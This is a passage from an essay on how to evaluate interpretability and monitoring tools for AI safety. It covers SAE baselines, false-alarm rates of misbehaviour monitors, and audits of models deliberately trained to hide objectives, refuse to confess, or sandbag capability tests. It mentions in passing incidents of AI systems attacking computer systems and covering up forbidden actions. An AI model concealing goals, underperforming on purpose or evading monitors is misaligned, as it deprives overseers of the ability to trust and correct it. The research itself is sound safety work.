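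| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they take the best baseline for each metric separately, and no single baseline matches on all of them. In their significance tests, with 30 comparisons per metric, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on RAVEL. If there were no real differences, one or two out of 30 would be significant by chance. With only three seeds per SAE, the comparisons that weren't significant don't establish equality.

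Baselines that freeze the decoder are also poor controls for sparse probing and explanation scores, because these metrics depend only on the encoder, which can still learn. The frozen encoder is the relevant control for them, and it does clearly worse. It scores 0.638 on probing with one feature, and only about 30% of its features have an explanation score above 0.7.

RAVEL needs a different correction. It averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, so it hardly edits anything. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE (0.512) and the baselines (0.49 to 0.51) tied because none of them could edit the model.

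The soft-frozen decoder isn't fully random, because its directions can still move toward concepts during training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A dictionary direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with the concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That may be enough for a successful edit. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which restricts similarity with the concept to about 0.3, and the RAVEL score was still 0.681. This result is the best evidence for their more modest conclusion that good scores on these metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

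### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives.

Méloux and colleagues, who also ran the bootstrap study of circuits, argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem. They list saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuits as methods that can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their first remedy is to turn the control into a significance test. The researcher randomises the network B times, applies the method to each copy, and computes

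p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least 20 random networks.

They compared linear probes on every layer of BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The probes on BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but they were not significantly better than those on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. Probes were also used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained network's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones.

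The sentiment result is consistent with BERT having information about sentiment, because words like "wonderful" carry it into the network and random layers pass it on. A comparison with guessing tests whether the information is present, which is enough for someone who only wants to sort reviews. To claim that BERT computes sentiment, one needs a comparison with random networks, which tests whether the trained network adds to the information, and evidence that the model uses what it computes.

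Méloux and colleagues consider false positives an easier problem than having several incompatible explanations fit the same trained network. This can happen when either of two redundant mechanisms is enough for a task. Comparing a circuit that has only one of the mechanisms with a random network wouldn't reveal the other, but an intervention can. In their example, two nodes A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, although a circuit with only B predicts 0. Where no such intervention is available, they want researchers to report all the explanations that fit. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

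### Different seeds, different features

SAEs are a practical example of several explanations fitting one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

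The 30% figure depends on the SAEs and how they are trained. Agreement fell with more features or more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Standard and Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller standard SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Agreement can also be an artefact of a shared seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which may have made it easier for other researchers to match their features across layers.

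These results are evidence against the idea that an SAE lists all of a model's features. Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a detection score of 0.87, but the second SAE had no similar feature. The model may therefore still represent a concept that is missing from one SAE. Retraining an SAE may also remove a feature that someone's alarm depends on.

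Other uses of SAEs are less affected. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the features that depend most on the seed tend to matter least individually.

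Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same subspace, a smaller set of dimensions within the activations, across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time but learned different directions within the plane, so each of those directions reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

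They also ran the control on a random GPT-2, where the share of stable features fell sharply but explanation scores could remain high. So agreement between seeds can detect learning when explanation scores don't, at least in this model. This seems odd if random networks mostly yield features for single words, since those should reappear across seeds. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so each SAE could learn a different selection of words.

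Using agreement to rank SAE types produces a complete reversal. These are results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K. Ranking the SAEs by explained variance gives the exact reverse of ranking them by stability. Stability doesn't show which SAE is best, because SAEs trained with different seeds can all share the same error. In the toy model from the section on sparsity, training at too low an L0 moved SAEs away from the correct features even when they started with those features.

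### Other models, layers and texts

Most of this evidence comes from a few small open models. SAEBench's main collection covers one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma 2 2B, and its random-network control adds only Pythia-1B. Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family. A ranking from one layer may not hold elsewhere. For example, Paulo and Belrose found that in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia, SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more between seeds than SAEs on the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features were generally more stable across seeds in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but some Pythia models did not follow this pattern.

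The ranking of the fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also changed with the layer and model. On sparse probing with one feature, BatchTopK led JumpReLU by 0.721 to 0.704 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but JumpReLU led by 0.813 to 0.806 at layer 19 and by 0.798 to 0.766 on Llama 3 8B. The standard deviations are around 0.03, so both the individual leads and the changes in ranking could be noise. A test on only one layer could therefore have favored either one.

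A larger reversal occurred on *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, followed by BatchTopK and JumpReLU. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same three types with K at 20, JumpReLU scored highest (0.44), followed by BatchTopK (0.32) and Matryoshka (0.31). The two studies used different SAE settings and slightly different similarity scores, so rankings can differ even on the same data set with known features. Dictionary width could matter, since Karvonen and colleagues warn that Matryoshka's advantages on SAEBench may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries.

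Testing more model families makes a lucky win less likely. If two methods were equally good, the same method would win on three out of three unrelated families one time in four, and on five out of five one time in 16. Layers of the same model don't count as separate tests in this calculation.

The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of model. Explanation scores for the same features barely agree between corpora, and circuits change with the sample of prompts. In November 2026 testingthewaters made this the main objection to Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable. Testingthewaters argued that interpretability is meant to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, and that an explanation that works on familiar text may be of little use for that. The post's author asked which texts Goodfire used, and suggested trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks,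 tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt. The author also proposed just reading the prompt as a simple baseline, to test whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better.

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that neurons are harder to read on such texts. But its concern is reasonable, because averages can hide rare failures. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weaker neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9% on average. The average would be the same if the loss doubled on jailbreaks that made up 1% of the text and rose by 1.9% on the rest. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would show whether this happens.

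## What evaluation of safety tools would need

Averages can hide rare failures, which matter most when a company relies on an interpretability tool to catch or explain misbehaviour, as some companies now do. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main goals are to monitor models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

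The first goal has become more urgent because a model's written reasoning may reveal less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. The second goal arose because AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know why the model acted as it did.

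A wrong ranking of tools would cause harm in both monitoring and investigations. A company that picks the worse of two monitors will miss misbehaviour the other would have caught, or will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. In an investigation, a misleading tool can lead engineers to repair training data unrelated to the problem, and the behaviour may return in the next model.

### Choosing the metric from the decision

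The metric should follow from the decision that the tool informs. Someone who runs a monitor decides which actions to stop or send to a reviewer, so the relevant measure is how much misbehaviour the monitor catches at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle. An investigator decides what to fix, so the best measure is how often an investigation finds the true cause within a given budget, with other evidence to confirm it. A company that audits a model before release decides whether to release it, so it needs to know how many bad models the audit catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags.

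Reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and explanation scores matter here only if they predict those results, and the evidence that they do is weak. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has come to a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress empirically.

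### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get credit for a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's classifier for flagging attempts to escape a testing environment. How useful such monitors are depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is.

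Take a detector with a recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of real cases, and a false-positive rate of 1%. If one action in 10,000 is a real case, a million actions include 100. The detector catches 95 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, which is about 1%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

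where r is the recall, b the base rate (the share of actions that are real cases) and f the false-positive rate. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Real cases caught per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

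This detector would look excellent on a test set where half the examples are misbehaviour, because 99% of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm can be worth having even if only about 1% of its flags are correct. A reviewer would have to read 10,000 random actions to find one real case, but only about 106 flagged ones. A slower, more expensive second check could reduce the work further. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, which is doubtful if the same misleading wording affects both.

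Comparisons of monitors should fix the false-positive rate in advance, because the ranking can depend on it. In this invented example, A is the better detector if reviewers can handle 10,000 false alarms per million actions, and B is better if they can handle only 100:

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.01% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 20% |
| B | 85% | 60% |

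AUC, the usual score in the detection studies described earlier, barely reflects this difference. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, so false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to it. Two detectors with an AUC of 0.99 can have very different recall at the false-positive rates a company would use.

Low false-positive rates take a lot of data to measure. If a detector raises no alarms on n harmless examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no alarms. The examples should come from real use, because researchers' test prompts are often cleaner and easier.

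### The hidden-objective game

For investigations and release audits, the closest existing test uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors then try to find the behaviour, which the researchers already know. In 2025 Marks and other Anthropic researchers ran such a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score an AI's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

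*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which four human teams tried to find out what a model was hiding, and three succeeded. This shows that an audit can work, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. The same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so later studies have replaced them with AI agents.

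One of these studies tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. Like an SAE, an NLA encodes an activation and reconstructs it, but the encoding is ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns the activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

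That accuracy doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details about the text the model is reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts that way.

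Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help auditors. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the Haiku model with different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

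This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something the other tools missed, but four details make 12% to 15% an uncertain guide to other audits:

- The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer didn't mention reward models at all. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
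- The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented study. The SAE, which was trained on the same kind of generic text, had no such start.
- The researchers added a clause to an older grading rubric so that it would credit evidence from the model's internals. They had good reason to, because the old rubric undervalued such reports, but the change favours tools that read internals. Results under both rubrics would show by how much.
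- The budgets were not matched. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of NLA training alone took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half.

The benefit of NLAs also depended on the metric, since they helped agents find the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They would have been much more useful to an auditor who wants to know what connects the behaviours than to one who wants a list of behaviours to fix.

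Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents tended to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there when they could. With only the first-stage documents, plain search usually found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

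All of those audits concern one model. AuditBench has 56, made by training Llama 3.3 70B in four ways for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

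The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set-up. These are some of the success rates over all the models:

| Additional tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
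| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Completing text without chat formatting, many prompts at once | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, many prompts at once | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program, Petri | No | 30.9% |
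| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The five tools that use activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

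Some tools revealed useful evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used the single-prompt text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent investigated a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. A tool's standalone score therefore can't replace testing the tool with the person or program that will use it.

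The comparison between tools that use activations and tools that don't is not fully even, although the agent has the same 25,000-token limit with each. The limit covers what the agent writes but not what the tools return. One call to a many-prompt tool can return 100 replies of up to 128 tokens, so two calls can give the agent as much text as it may write in the whole audit. A separate language model writes the prompts for these calls, and the agent can steer it with a hint. The SAE tool accepts no input and always returns features for the same 50 prompts. Part of the best tools' lead may come from more sampling and help with writing prompts, and an SAE tool that the agent could direct might do better.

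Tuning raises another doubt, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in their results for single behaviours. In a case study on one of the 12, the agent discovered a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat. None of the 12 had KTO training, so overfitting may explain some of the tools' poor results on KTO-trained models. It probably isn't the main reason, because the tools that use activations also failed to help much on models that had learned from example conversations, and six of those models were in the tuning set.

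This benchmark does not penalise the agent for wrong guesses. The agent gets ten guesses, and every model has a planted behaviour. A good control would be to have the agent make ten guesses without talking to the model, since behaviours such as flattery are obvious guesses. Another would be to include models with no planted behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. In this game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which ones. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models, an error that can't show up in a benchmark without harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so that score doesn't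 show that the team did worse than chance. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A common objection to all these tests is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow topic changes a small part of its internal activity in a recognisable way, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit. A bad tendency that emerged gradually over months of varied training might not produce such a recognisable change.

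On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to hide something may be harder to catch than models that developed the behaviour by accident, since accidental cheating might show in a model's written reasoning. Success rates on model organisms are therefore a poor estimate of success on natural cases, and nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

For choosing a tool, the ranking matters more than the success rate. The ranking on planted behaviours would carry over to natural ones if natural behaviours were harder for every tool by about the same amount. AuditBench gives reason to doubt that, because changing only the training method turned several helpful tools into harmful ones, and moving from planted to natural behaviours is probably a larger change. Tests on several kinds of model organism are still useful, because a tool that ranks first on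 all of them is a safer choice than one that ranks first only on models trained on documents.

Natural cases bring a different problem, because people often can't agree on what counts as one. A detector of deception needs examples that are known to be deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field doesn't have them. Safety researchers worry about strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may only be responding to a trigger, without trying to make her believe anything false.

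Role-play is even harder to label. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its character's posture, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen, and that false answer may not have been a lie.

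Smith and colleagues think model organisms are useful but don't solve this, because the beliefs and motives of a model trained to deceive are just as hard to establish. The audits above mostly avoid the problem by defining success as finding a behaviour or a documented cause. Their results support claims that a tool finds hidden behaviours of that kind, but not that it detects deceptive intent.

When there are no labels, researchers can at least test whether a measurement changes in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion itself, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The NLA signal was more common on tests than in real use, rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

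These checks support the direction of the signal but not its size. On a blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor because the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A result slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of suspicion, though the results of 16% and 26% on two coding tests are more convincing.

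### How many audits are enough

Suppose one tool leads to a successful audit 60% of the time and another 75% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs needed with each tool:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 to 80% power, so the study would detect the difference four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75, n is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 runs with each tool. Telling 60% from 70% would take about 350. Detecting a gap like the one between audits with and without an NLA, say 13.5% against 3%, would take about 100.

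These numbers assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on one model aren't. In AuditBench, the agent with plain chat detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Further runs on those models would mostly confirm that this behaviour is easy to find. If two tools are tested on separate sets of models with m runs on each model, the required number of runs grows by a factor of

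1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the same measure that van der Ben and colleagues used for explanation scores. With 16 runs per model and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 5.5, so each tool needs about 825 runs on 52 models instead of 150. Even with unlimited runs per model, each tool would need at least 45 models.

Testing both tools on the same models is more efficient, because differences in difficulty then affect both. The number of models needed then depends mainly on how much the gap between the tools varies from model to model. If the gap averages 15 points with a standard deviation of 25, about 31 models are enough to detect it with 16 runs per tool on each model. Unlimited runs would reduce that only to 22.

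AuditBench has more models than that number, 56, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and the four models that share a behaviour are not independent cases. If the gap between two methods varies by 25 points across behaviours, a comparison on 14 behaviours can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points over plain chat would be detectable, but its leads of 5 and 6 points over the next two tools would be too small.

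### A protocol for testing a safety tool

The following nine steps are a proposal and not an existing standard. Each is a response to a failure that experiments have already shown.

1. State the claim, the metric and the intended use before testing. For a monitor, this includes the false-positive rate. The SAE architecture that steered best changed with the way researchers selected features, so anyone free to choose afterwards could have supported several claims.

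2. Include strong baselines that don't use the model's internals, as well as simple ones that do. Prompting beat SAE features at steering, and linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests. In an audit, the strongest baseline so far is an agent that can sample replies to many prompts at once.

3. Give each method a comparable budget, and publish what it used. Re-tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first among three designs. The budget of an audit should include the computing time of the tools and any helper models, the cost of training the tool, and the hours that people spent developing it.

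4. Choose settings on one set of models and report results on another. The second set should contain different behaviours and at least one training method that the first lacks. Holding out only some versions of a behaviour would let a tool profit from what its developers learned from the others.

5. Repeat the runs and report intervals. Drawing different text snippets was enough to change the explanation scores of the same features. In an audit, the interval should treat each behaviour as one case, for the reason given above, and a lead inside the interval should count as a tie.

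6. Add random controls. Explanation scores for SAEs on random networks overlapped with those for trained ones. In an audit, researchers could give the agent the right tool with output from the wrong model. If it does equally well, the content of the output isn't what helps, and if it does equally badly, the tool may simply be distracting it.

7. Test several unrelated models and kinds of text. The feature-selection method of Jørgensen and Hansen worked on Gemma 2 9B and failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Monitors in particular need separate results for jailbreaks, other languages and long agent tasks.

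8. Finish with blind audits of new models, some of which have nothing to hide. Neither the auditors nor the tool's developers should know which ones those are or how many there are. The people who grade the reports shouldn't know which tool an auditor used.

9. Report every metric separately. The circuit benchmark *MIB* had one winner for performing a task and another for matching the model, and an average would have hidden that. An audit should give separate figures for behaviours found, causes identified, false accusations and cost.

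A tool can pass all nine steps and still fail on a natural case that resembles none of the planted ones. The protocol lowers the chance that a ranking results from how the test was set up, but a company should still keep other safeguards. After incidents it reported in July 2026, Anthropic found that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several.

### Cost and independence

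Automated audits make most of this practical. Testing two tools on 56 models with 16 runs each takes 1,792 audits. At 25,000 tokens per audit, the agent would write about 45 million tokens, not counting tool output. Human audits take much longer. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, 150 audits with each of two tools would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years for one person. It makes sense to rank tools with agents and then have people repeat a few audits, mainly to see whether the agents' difficulties with a tool also affect people.

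The full protocol would be excessive for a small research project. A paper that compares two probes can skip the blind audit, but it can state its metric, tune the baseline and report intervals with little extra work. The more laborious steps are reasonable when a company intends to cite the tool as a reason to release a model.

Developers are in the best position to run such tests because they have the models, the training data and the logs, but they also have a stake in the result. An outside group could hold the test models and the answers, while the developer supplies access and computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it intends to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators are to verify safety practices and report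 incidents, and testing the tools behind those practices would be a natural addition.

The outside group would also have to keep producing new test models. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs, which helps other researchers develop tools, but future AI agents may learn the answers from the published paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor partly because it didn't know about the original hidden-objective game. A public benchmark is therefore suitable for developing tools, but the final test needs unpublished models.

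### Room for exploratory work

Strict benchmarks could discourage researchers from trying new ideas. A new method usually performs worse at first than an old one that many people have tuned, and requiring it to win immediately would have ended some useful research. Benchmarks also draw researchers to problems with known answers. If only measurable progress counted, researchers might neglect deception that models don't put into words, which is hard to label and may be the most dangerous kind.

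The protocol should therefore apply to claims that a tool is reliable or better than another, not to exploratory findings made with it, which need their own confirmation. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and NLA descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples had the question translated into English but not the answer. They searched for such examples and found them. This discovery supports the explanation regardless of how well NLAs do on a benchmark, though one success doesn't show how often similar leads are wrong.
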